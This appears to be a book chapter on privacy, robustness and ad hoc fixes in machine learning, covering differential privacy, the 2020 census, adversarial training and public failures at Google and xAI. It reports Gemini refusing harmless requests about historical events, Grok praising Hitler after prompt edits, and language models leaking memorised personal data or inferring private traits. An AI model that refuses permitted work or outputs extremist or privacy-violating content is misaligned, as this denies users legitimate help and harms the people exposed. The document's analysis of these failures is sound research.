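Suppose a clinic has 40 patients with HIV, and a neighbour knows about all of them except Mary. If the clinic publishes the exact number, he can work out that she is the fortieth. The clinic can prevent this by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are likely and large ones rare. The probability density of an error z is

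(ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|)

Removing Mary lowers the true count by one, which shifts this curve sideways by one. The shift changes the height of the curve at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise, a measure of its typical size, is √2/ε.

| ε | Largest change in any probability | A 50% suspicion about Mary can rise to at most | Standard deviation of the noise |
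|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 14 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% | 0.14 |

An error of 14 would ruin a count of 40 but hardly matter in a count of 40,000. Protecting privacy therefore reduces the usefulness of published statistics more for small groups than for large ones.

The neighbour could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers. With ε at 0.1 and fresh noise each time, the average would have a standard deviation of only 1.4. But the ε values add up, to 10 in this case, so the publisher can track the growing risk. It sets a total in advance, called a privacy budget, and stops answering when the budget runs out. Dwork calls the choice of ε "a social question". The choice is complicated because people appear in many datasets over a lifetime, and each one adds to what others can learn about them.

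### Private training, federated learning and unlearning

Engineers can apply the same idea to training a model. In ordinary training, a program calculates a gradient for each example, which is a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust the model to reduce its error on that example. In private training, the program also shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, a step called clipping, and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before it adjusts the model. Clipping limits how much one example can change the model, and the noise obscures the remaining effect. The guarantee is usually slightly weaker than the one above, because it adds a small number δ, such as one in a million, to the right-hand side of the inequality.

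People often mention two other techniques alongside differential privacy, but neither gives the same guarantee by itself. In federated learning, each phone or hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes, which a central server averages. Google has trained its phone keyboard to suggest words this way. The raw data never reach the server, so a thief who breaks into it will not find them. However, the changes can reveal some of the data, and the finished model may still memorise them. To reduce these risks, engineers can cap the size of each participant's changes and add noise to them, which makes the process differentially private.

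When people ask a company to delete their data after a model has been trained on it, machine unlearning aims to remove the data's influence from the model. Retraining the model without the data is sure to work but can be very expensive. Unlearning methods instead try to adjust the existing model until it resembles the one that retraining would have produced. For large neural networks, these methods usually come without a proof. The evidence that they worked is that attempts to extract the data failed, but a better attempt might succeed. Unlearning also cannot take back anything the model has already output to users.

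### Smoking and cancer

Differential privacy protects a person's contribution to the data, but not everything that others might learn about that person. Dwork illustrates this with a smoker named Mary. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen even if she had not taken part, so her participation did not cause the harm. The finding may also help her, if it persuades her to quit smoking. A privacy rule that prevented such findings would prevent medical research.

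Researchers disagreed about this in 2021. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) used American census data to predict voters' race from their surnames and addresses, and tested the predictions on about 5.8 million voters in North Carolina. The predictions were as accurate with differentially private data as with older data, and the researchers concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Dwork and nine other experts replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the method had worked as intended. They considered such predictions science rather than a privacy violation, because a prediction of this kind comes from a pattern in the population and changes when the person moves house.

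Differential privacy does not prevent a model from inferring sensitive facts about people from general patterns, and many people would object to a stranger working out their ethnicity from their name and street. A retailer could use a model with a very small ε to guess which customers are pregnant, while revealing very little about any one customer whose purchases it learned from. The guarantee also does not depend on what the data are for, so a police force could train a model with the same guarantee to pick out people who are likely to join a protest.

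Dwork wrote that people usually associate a loss of privacy with failing to control who has access to information, where it flows or what it is used for. Differential privacy concerns the problem that remains even when all of these are controlled.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information about a person should flow according to the norms of the setting in which that person shared it. She calls this theory contextual integrity. The norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. A patient who tells her doctor about her depression expects the doctor to discuss it with a specialist but not with her employer.

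By the standard of contextual integrity, whether a disclosure is appropriate does not depend only on whether noise has been added. A specialist needs to know exactly who the patient is, and adding noise to the patient's file would be dangerous. A clinic that sells statistics to an insurer does wrong if its patients never expected the insurer to see them, even if the statistics are differentially private. But contextual integrity relies on norms, which may be unjust in established settings and missing in new ones. Chatbots, for example, are so new that people may reasonably disagree about where a conversation with one should go. Nissenbaum proposes asking whether a flow of information serves the purposes of its setting, but that requires judgement, and an engineer cannot check it with a formula.

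The two approaches work best together. A hospital can use Nissenbaum's questions to decide whether researchers should have its data, then use differential privacy to limit what readers can learn about individual patients from the tables the researchers publish.

Other critics think any approach based on individuals is too narrow. Hagendorff points to newer ideas of group and predictive privacy, which treat privacy as something people can protect only collectively. Mary, for instance, would need a rule about what insurers may do with the finding, since other smokers will supply the data she withholds. American law has had such a rule for genetic information since 2008, when Congress barred health insurers from using it to set premiums. Hagendorff also warns that protecting individual data can make profiling worse, because an organisation that knows less about a person may rely more on crude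 stereotypes about that person's group.

### The cost to small groups

Private training usually makes a model less accurate. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that small groups can lose much more accuracy than large ones. Its clearest experiment trained a model to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500.

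| Training method | Accuracy on twos | Accuracy on eights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| Private (ε of about 6) | 98% | 77% |

Each batch of 256 training images contained only two or three eights. Because the model had seen so few, it made large errors on them, which produced large gradients that clipping then cut down. Clipping alone lowered the accuracy on eights to 93%, and combining it with noise caused most of the loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern when they trained a model to classify faces as male or female using 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces.

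These groups were extremely small by design, and a group's loss of accuracy can also depend on how varied its data are and which model learns from them. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) confirmed a large loss for a rare class of images, but found that on two datasets about people the minority group did not always lose more accuracy.

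A group that gets worse predictions may also get less privacy. The usual ε is an upper limit on everyone's exposure, and most people's is lower. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) estimated actual exposure for each group. In a test on photographs of faces, the average ε was 35.1% higher for Asian people, for whom the model was least accurate, than for Indian people, for whom it was most accurate. People whose data look unusual to a model have more influence on it, which makes them easier to detect in the training data.

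Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the obvious remedy, giving the small group more weight during training, invalidates the usual privacy proof, which assumes a fixed limit on each example's influence. Another private method, PATE, trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions through a noisy vote. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, PATE creates smaller gaps between groups at similar levels of privacy. A developer who wants to check this for a particular system needs the same sensitive data that other fairness tests require.

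### The American census

The US Census Bureau has to publish detailed population figures without identifying anyone. From 1990 to 2010 it relied on swapping, which exchanged the records of similar households in different places. The bureau then tested this protection by linking its 2010 records to commercial data, and found it could re-identify more than 52 million people, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). For 2020 it switched to differential privacy. It left the state totals exact, since they determine each state's seats in Congress, and added noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts.

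Some critics disputed the test. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that one can guess people's race about as well by assuming that everybody on a block belongs to its largest racial group, which is right 75% of the time. If so, part of the supposed attack was the kind of inference that Dwork regards as harmless. But this guess is always wrong about the only Black family on a white block, the sort of household that most needs protection.

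Other critics worried that the figures would be inaccurate. After studying an early version of the system, Kenny told Harvard Magazine that it had a "shocking bias" against more diverse areas. Two years later, his team had better data and a revised system to examine. In *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023) found that the average bias was close to zero and that counts of racial groups were about as accurate as under swapping. The population of a census block was off by 4.9 people on average, compared with an error of about 5.5 from people whom the census missed or counted wrongly.

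That error is still large for a block with 23 residents, the median number. Swapping had left block totals exact, so this was a loss of accuracy, and errors were larger for Hispanic and multiracial people. Some of the error came from the adjustments the bureau makes after adding noise, so that no count is negative and all the tables agree. These adjustments greatly reduce the overall error, which averaged 39.1 people per block beforehand, but they also tend to add two or three people to small blocks and take them from large ones.

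In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned all noise, including swapping. A spokesperson told NPR that the "indiscriminate use" of noise had undermined confidence in the figures, but gave no examples when asked (Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026)). The bureau may now only coarsen its statistics, for instance by rounding or grouping ages into ranges, or withhold them as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) calls this a positive shift, but says it can mean less detail about small places and groups.

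Coarsening may also fail to protect people. Dwork and six colleagues show this with an invented county in *An American privacy emergency*. The county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid exposing any single firm, the bureau publishes only combined figures. With some numbers filled in, they might be:

| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
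| Both firms in South Bend | 28 |
| Both firms in North Bend | 17 |
| Both breweries | 20 |
| The two publicly owned firms (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 32 |

Adding the last two totals gives 52, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting South Bend's 28 leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. The other three firms' numbers follow by subtraction. Rounding, which the order allows, would make these answers approximate. But nobody will know how much the published tables reveal without checking every combination of them.

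The best argument for differential privacy is that it replaces this guesswork with a proof. The publisher can state the worst case in advance, and that limit holds even if an attacker later gets a faster computer or a new database. The publisher can also disclose the method and the size of the noise so that researchers can allow for the error, whereas swapping worked only if the bureau kept the details secret.

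A mathematical guarantee of privacy can also outlast a legal one. Jacob Oertel, a reader who commented on the post by Dwork and her colleagues, recalls that Congress suspended the confidentiality of the census in 1942 and that the government used the data to help locate Japanese Americans for internment. A future Congress could suspend confidentiality again, but it could not remove the noise from tables already published. As Oertel admits, the noise would not protect the original records, which are what the government used in 1942. Despite the proof, officials abandoned the method for future tables, much as British police chiefs withdrew their stricter face-matching threshold.

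### Language models that remember and guess

Language models can repeat parts of their training data word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some passages had appeared in only one training document. Differential privacy is meant to prevent this kind of leak by limiting how much a model's behaviour depends on any one document.

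Developers have often applied private training only at the last stage, when they adapt a finished model to new data such as hospital records. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details from the web, and later training does not erase them. Google trained its VaultGemma model, which has one billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. Its ε is at most 2, which is strict for a language model, but the guarantee covers passages of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than people. Somebody whose address appears on hundreds of web pages therefore gets much weaker protection than somebody whose address appears once. Google also estimated that the model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier, which few companies would accept in a commercial product.

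A language model can expose private facts about people by guessing them, even if it has memorised nothing. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models Reddit comments and asked them for facts such as the writer's location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, the writer complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual way of turning at a junction that is associated with Melbourne. Models have become far more capable since then.

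Differential privacy cannot prevent this, because the writer's comments were in the question, not the training data. The model needs only general knowledge about how people in Melbourne drive, just as Mary's insurer needs only general knowledge about smoking. A developer could train the model to refuse such requests, but somebody could use another model that does not. A law against acting on the guesses, like the one that stops American health insurers from using genetic information, would apply whichever model made them. It would be harder to enforce, since an employer who has guessed that an applicant is pregnant can reject her without giving that as the reason.

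## Robustness to attack and changed conditions

A model can satisfy a fairness metric and a privacy guarantee in its developers' tests and still fail in use. Sometimes a person causes the failure by altering the input, for instance by adding faint noise to a picture so that the software misclassifies it. A model can also fail without interference when it is used in conditions that its training data did not cover, as may have happened when Amsterdam's welfare model began scoring all applicants. Protection against either problem counts as robustness, but the remedies have little in common. Engineers have to plan for the worst input an attacker could find, while preparing for changed conditions requires them to find out what the model actually learned.

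### Training against the worst small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would notice little or no difference. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "cat" and "ship", are very vulnerable to such inputs. The main defence is adversarial training, and its standard form comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

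Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an opponent has made the worst change allowed:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is the change, S is the set of allowed changes, L is the loss and E is the average over all examples. For small pictures, S usually contains every change that moves each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

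The program alternates between searching S for the change that raises the loss most and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. Suppose one model has an average loss of 1 on unaltered pictures and 9 on the worst altered versions, while another has losses of 2 and 3. Ordinary training favours the first model and adversarial training the second, even though the second does worse on the pictures people normally give it.

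If the true worst loss within S is small, no allowed change can make the model give a wrong answer. But the program cannot check every change in S, and a better search might find one that causes a higher loss.

### How published defences have fared

Many defences have looked strong only because their inventors tested them against weak attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and defeated six completely and one partly. The other two both used adversarial training, and the better of them classified only 47% of pictures correctly under attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated 13 more, although their inventors had tried to test each one against attacks tailored to it. Athalye and colleagues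 point out that a single working attack is enough to defeat a defence, so a defender has to show that none works.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, now tests them all with the same four attacks. The table shows the most robust model on each of three RobustBench benchmarks, using figures from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Benchmark | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
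|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet test allows changes only half as large as the other two tests do. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack has risen from 46% in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues published their method. The ranking may understate what current methods can do, because its newest model dates from 2024. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements of other ranked ImageNet models, and one that recognised 79.1% of unaltered pictures still recognised only 53.1% under attack.

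The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often differ in design from the defended ones. When Bunzel compared defended and ordinary models of the same design, the defended models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. A company that rarely faces attacks might reasonably decide that this loss is too large.

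Perfect accuracy under attack may be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) predicts that larger models and more data would raise accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 images to about 90% and no further. Matching human accuracy would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the best chips then available. People also scored only about 90% in the paper's small experiment, because some attacks changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The paper also cites research suggesting that making large language models robust may be impractical or even futile.

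### A guarantee within a radius

Certified defences are meant to end this contest by proving that a model is robust to a given range of attacks. The best known is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Earlier researchers had derived a weaker guarantee from differential privacy, since noise can hide a small change to a picture much as it hides one person's data.

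To classify a picture, the program makes many copies, adds random noise to each and chooses the class that the model gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common class has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, no change smaller than the radius R can alter the answer:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and these two probabilities, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers a change of 16 out of 255 to each of 100 pixel values. The guarantee works because a small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, which is not enough to overturn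 a large majority. The program has to estimate pA and pB from a sample, so the guarantee holds with very high probability, not certainty.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the best smoothed model for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of unaltered pictures, and both right and certified on 49%. For a radius of 3, these figures fell to 44% and 12%.

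The certificate covers only the kind of change the engineers specified. Rotating a picture by a few degrees alters a large share of its pixel values, so the result can lie far outside the radius even though a person would hardly notice. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a model that gave every picture the same label would earn a certificate for all of them. A picture an attacker has already altered can earn one too. Cullen and colleagues fear that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security" if buyers conclude that a certified model needs no other protection.

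### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Adversarial training and certificates do little about shortcut features, which predict the label in the training data but have little to do with what users care about. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found one in chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of which were labeled "pneumonia", and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1.2% of which were.

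The model's AUC is the probability that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Guessing would give 0.5. The model achieved 0.931 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, where its training X-rays came from, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at any of them, would have achieved 0.861 on the first set.

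A second model identified which of the two institutions an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have hidden the institution, because most other parts of the image also revealed it.

To test whether the unequal pneumonia rates were the cause, the researchers built training sets of equal size that differed only in those rates.

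| Pneumonia rate in the data, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same two institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored in internal tests and the worse it scored elsewhere. Balancing pneumonia rates across hospitals addresses this cause directly, because the hospital then no longer predicts the disease, but it requires discarding data. The balanced model did worse in Indiana than the original, which was trained on several times as many X-rays. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

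Zech and colleagues recommend testing models at a variety of outside hospitals. This can expose a shortcut but does not remove it, and it will miss shortcuts that exist at every hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Such a model could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Developers can avoid this only by deciding exactly which patients the model is for and testing it on them.

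The same fault appeared in models for detecting COVID-19. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that such models were accurate on X-rays from sources in their training data but inaccurate on those from other sources. According to *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, a systematic review of COVID-19 models for chest scans judged that flaws and biases left them with no potential clinical use.

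### Robust for whom?

Patients and doctors both want X-ray software to work, but people under police surveillance may have good reason to want face recognition to fail. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived". In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) ask whom it should be safe from. Security engineers call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker, but the software cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber.

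In one hypothetical case, a state uses face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest. The protesters put on masks, so the state adopts software that can recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing and glasses with patterns that confuse the software, and the state first strengthens the software and then starts identifying people by their walk. Engineers who work on these defences may be thinking only of criminals, but each improvement makes the protesters easier to identify.

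The paper concedes that this may seem far-fetched, and it gives no example of a defence that led to a protester's arrest. People do try to evade face recognition. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes a group whose members wear make-up designed to trick the software, though their real purpose is to protest against police use of it.

Stronger defences can also make a system harder to investigate. Outsiders can sometimes work out whether a particular photograph was in a model's training data, which could help the person in it to sue. Differential privacy, which protects people's personal information, makes this harder and so may also shield the company from legal claims.

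Albert and colleagues want companies to check how customers will use their systems and to refuse to strengthen those systems against protesters. They also propose features that record misuse or disable the software in response. They admit that such voluntary rules have had limited success in restraining the spyware industry, which suggests that legal limits would be needed as well.

Defenders of robustness research can reply that no use of AI is ethical unless the system is reliable. Zech and colleagues warn that doctors who overestimate a model's accuracy may harm patients. The unreliability of a face-recognition system is also poor protection for protesters, since the system may mistake one of them for a wanted criminal. False matches have already contributed to wrongful arrests.

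The reply is correct about hospitals, but it shows only that reliability is necessary. A defence that stops a thief from unlocking a stolen phone with a disguise may also help a government identify its critics through police cameras. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes police face recognition however accurate it is, so reliability does not answer its objection.

### Unequal protection

Robustness can also be unequal even when everyone wants it. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures in every class.

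| Class | Error after ordinary training | Error after adversarial training | Error under attack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

After ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every picture, so all four classes gained some protection. Cats gained the least and lost the most accuracy on unaltered pictures. A shortage of examples cannot explain the result for cats, although it partly explained why private training reduced accuracy for small groups.

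In relative terms, though, the error rate roughly tripled for both cats and cars, so the wider gap might simply reflect a less accurate model. Xu and colleagues considered this and analysed a simplified case with two classes, one tightly clustered and the other spread out. They proved that adversarial training moves the boundary between the classes towards the spread-out one, which was already harder to recognise. This raises the error for that class and lowers it for the compact one. Real pictures are more complicated, but the proof shows that a general loss of accuracy need not be the whole explanation.

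Engineers can narrow the gap between classes. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports 5–10% higher accuracy on the worst class than other methods. However, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), giving weaker classes more weight reduced overall accuracy or robustness.

The evidence is less clear for groups of people than for categories such as cats and cars. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) shows that a model can be equally accurate for two groups but easier to fool about one of them, because that group's cases lie closer to the boundary between decisions. The usual fairness metrics would not detect this because they count only the model's actual decisions. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) tested adversarial training on Adult, a standard dataset of American census records, and found that it barely changed the existing gap between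 groups on unaltered data. Adding an explicit limit on the gap cut it by about half, but lost 3 to 5 percentage points of the accuracy that adversarial training had gained.

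## Ad hoc corrections after public failures

Engineers can defend a model against the attacks they have thought of and test it at the hospitals they know about, but many failures come to light when somebody posts a screenshot of an offensive answer. The company then has to respond within hours or days, often before anyone knows what went wrong. Critics tend to call the response ad hoc, a term that philosophers of science have tried to define precisely.

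### Rescuing a theory

Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. When an observation contradicts a theory, its defenders can always add an assumption that explains the observation away. Popper objected to assumptions that do this without making the theory testable in any new way.

Alan Chalmers gives an example in his textbook *What Is This Thing Called Science?* The theory is that bread nourishes people, but in one French village most of those who eat the bread fall seriously ill, and many die. Someone could rescue the theory by saying that all bread nourishes except that batch, but this is ad hoc because it adds nothing new to check. Someone could instead say that all bread nourishes unless the wheat carried a certain fungus. That may be false, but scientists can look for the fungus and use the claim to predict which other loaves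 are dangerous.

Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague, applied the idea to a series of changes. He called a research programme degenerating if its defenders kept adjusting it after each surprise without predicting anything new.

A company that releases an AI product has a theory that the product behaves acceptably, and a screenshot of it failing is a counterexample. An ad hoc correction responds to a complaint by removing the reported failure, but nobody has derived the correction from the failure's cause or tested it on other cases. It acts on the output, or on instructions added when the model is in use, and leaves what the model has learned unchanged. Outsiders rarely see a company's tests, so to judge whether a correction was tested beyond the complaint, they usually have to try similar cases and see whether they still fail.

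### The missing gorillas

In 2015, soon after Google released its Photos app, software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries, so this was far more hurtful than an ordinary mix-up. Google apologised and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. An executive also promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*.

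Eight years later, The New York Times tested the app with 44 pictures for *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). The app found cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys in the collection. The only primates it could find were lemurs. Apple's app gave similar results, except that a search for "gorilla" returned a picture of Gorilla Tape. *Wired* had found baboons and orangutans in Google Photos in 2018, so Google may have widened the block since then.

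Google Lens, which searches the web using a picture, did not name a gorilla either. But it returned other photographs of gorillas as matches, which suggests that the software could recognise the animal and that Google was suppressing the word.

Two former employees told the New York Times that the training data had contained too few photographs of Black people, and that too few staff had tried the app before its release. Deleting a label does not fix either problem. Some years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, but the company corrected this before releasing the feature. Google says it has since made its image datasets more diverse. That work caused another scandal in 2019, when contractors collecting face scans for an Android phone feature reportedly targeted homeless people and students.

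It is unclear whether Google Photos can find pictures of gorillas in 2026, but the app still seems to block some search terms. In August, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) described a user who got no results for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana" but found the same pictures by typing "hemp". Nothing indicates that a scandal prompted this block, but it shows that a list of forbidden words has little to do with what is in the pictures.

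### A higher threshold for "gun"

In 2020 the research group AlgorithmWatch gave Google's image-labelling service, Google Vision, a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer. The service labelled it "gun". When the testers put a light overlay on the hand, the label changed to "tool". Kayser-Bril reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that Google apologised and that the service now shows "gun" only when its confidence is high.

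Raising the threshold can remove a reported error without closing the gap in scores that caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thermometer scores 65 for "gun" in a dark hand and 45 in a light one. With a threshold of 60, only the image with the dark hand gets the label. With a threshold of 80, neither image does, which resolves the complaint, but the 20-point gap remains. If a drill scores 85 in a dark hand and 65 in a light one, the service will again apply the label only to the image with the dark hand.

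AlgorithmWatch later found a related fault in Google Vision, which labelled a picture of dark-skinned cartoon characters "Mammals" but not a similar picture of lighter-skinned ones. In most of the other cartoons the group tried, darkening a character's skin was enough to produce an animal label. Kayser-Bril concludes that this is "not a bug that can be 'fixed'" but a continuation of institutional racism. That goes further than his evidence, since he also says that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit. If the cause is unbalanced data, engineers could do a lot to reduce the problem.

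### Adding variety to pictures

Image generators learn from existing pictures, and without correction they tend to show light-skinned men. In July 2022 OpenAI changed its generator DALL·E 2 so that requests that didn't specify a race or sex, such as one for a firefighter, would produce people who better reflected the world's population. The change acted on the system around the model. Users soon found evidence that OpenAI was adding words to their requests. When they asked for a person holding a sign without specifying its text, the sign sometimes read "black" or "female".

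OpenAI reported that after the correction, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the starting figure, so the share of users saying this could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 60%. The reported increase also does not measure whether the people shown suited the request. Still, OpenAI had measured an effect beyond the pictures that early users had flagged, so this correction was less ad hoc than deleting a label. In 2023 Sasha Luccioni and colleagues found that DALL·E 2 showed white men 97% of the time for words such as "CEO" and "director", though OpenAI's added words may not have been active in the version they tested.

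Google tried to avoid the same bias in its Gemini chatbot and overcorrected. In February 2024, three weeks after Gemini began making pictures of people, users posted images of a Black woman as a founding father of the United States and of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced them, but Google accepted that some of its images were wrong. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Such a rule suits a request for football players but not one for a German soldier in 1943.

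Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said the model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests. When the Associated Press tried it, Gemini declined to make images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square.

Google responded by stopping Gemini from making any pictures of people. This was as blunt as removing the gorilla label, but it was temporary. Some paying subscribers got the feature back that August, with a new image model. Google said it had improved its test sets and had staff try to provoke failures, but its announcement gave no figures for how often the old errors still occurred.

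### Rewriting Grok's instructions

A chatbot's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation and can change in minutes. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, complained that Grok was parroting established news media in an answer about political violence. In early July, xAI added an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in replies on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the new instruction.

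At that point xAI had not established the cause. Four days later it said that it had tested the instructions by removing some to see which mattered. It now blamed different lines, which outdated code had brought back into use for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which could lead it to answer extremist posts in an extremist tone.

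This second correction was much less ad hoc than the first, because xAI had looked for a cause by changing one thing and watching the result. xAI also removed the outdated code. Within days, users were asking a new version, Grok 4, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and answered "Hitler", and xAI adjusted the instructions again.

### One search at a time

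The best-documented corrections of 2026 concern Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. In January the *Guardian* reported that some gave dangerous health advice, such as that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat food. Experts said these patients need the opposite. Other summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, so people with serious liver disease might think they were well.

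Google removed the summaries for two questions about the normal range for liver tests. TechSpot reports that the *Guardian* could still get a summary by slightly rewording the questions. Hours after the *Guardian*'s report, TechCrunch tried rewordings such as "lft reference range" and got no summaries, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026), so Google had probably extended the block. Several other summaries the *Guardian* had criticised, on cancer and mental health, stayed up. Google defended them, saying they linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. It also said that it makes "broad improvements" when summaries lack context, but it did not describe any.

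Google had already made this kind of correction in 2024, when it took down a summary that called Barack Obama a Muslim president. A reporter for The National typed the same question without its question mark and got a correct answer (*Google takes down incorrect AI answer*, 2024). If a question mark can determine whether an answer is right, Google learns very little about other searches from correcting one.

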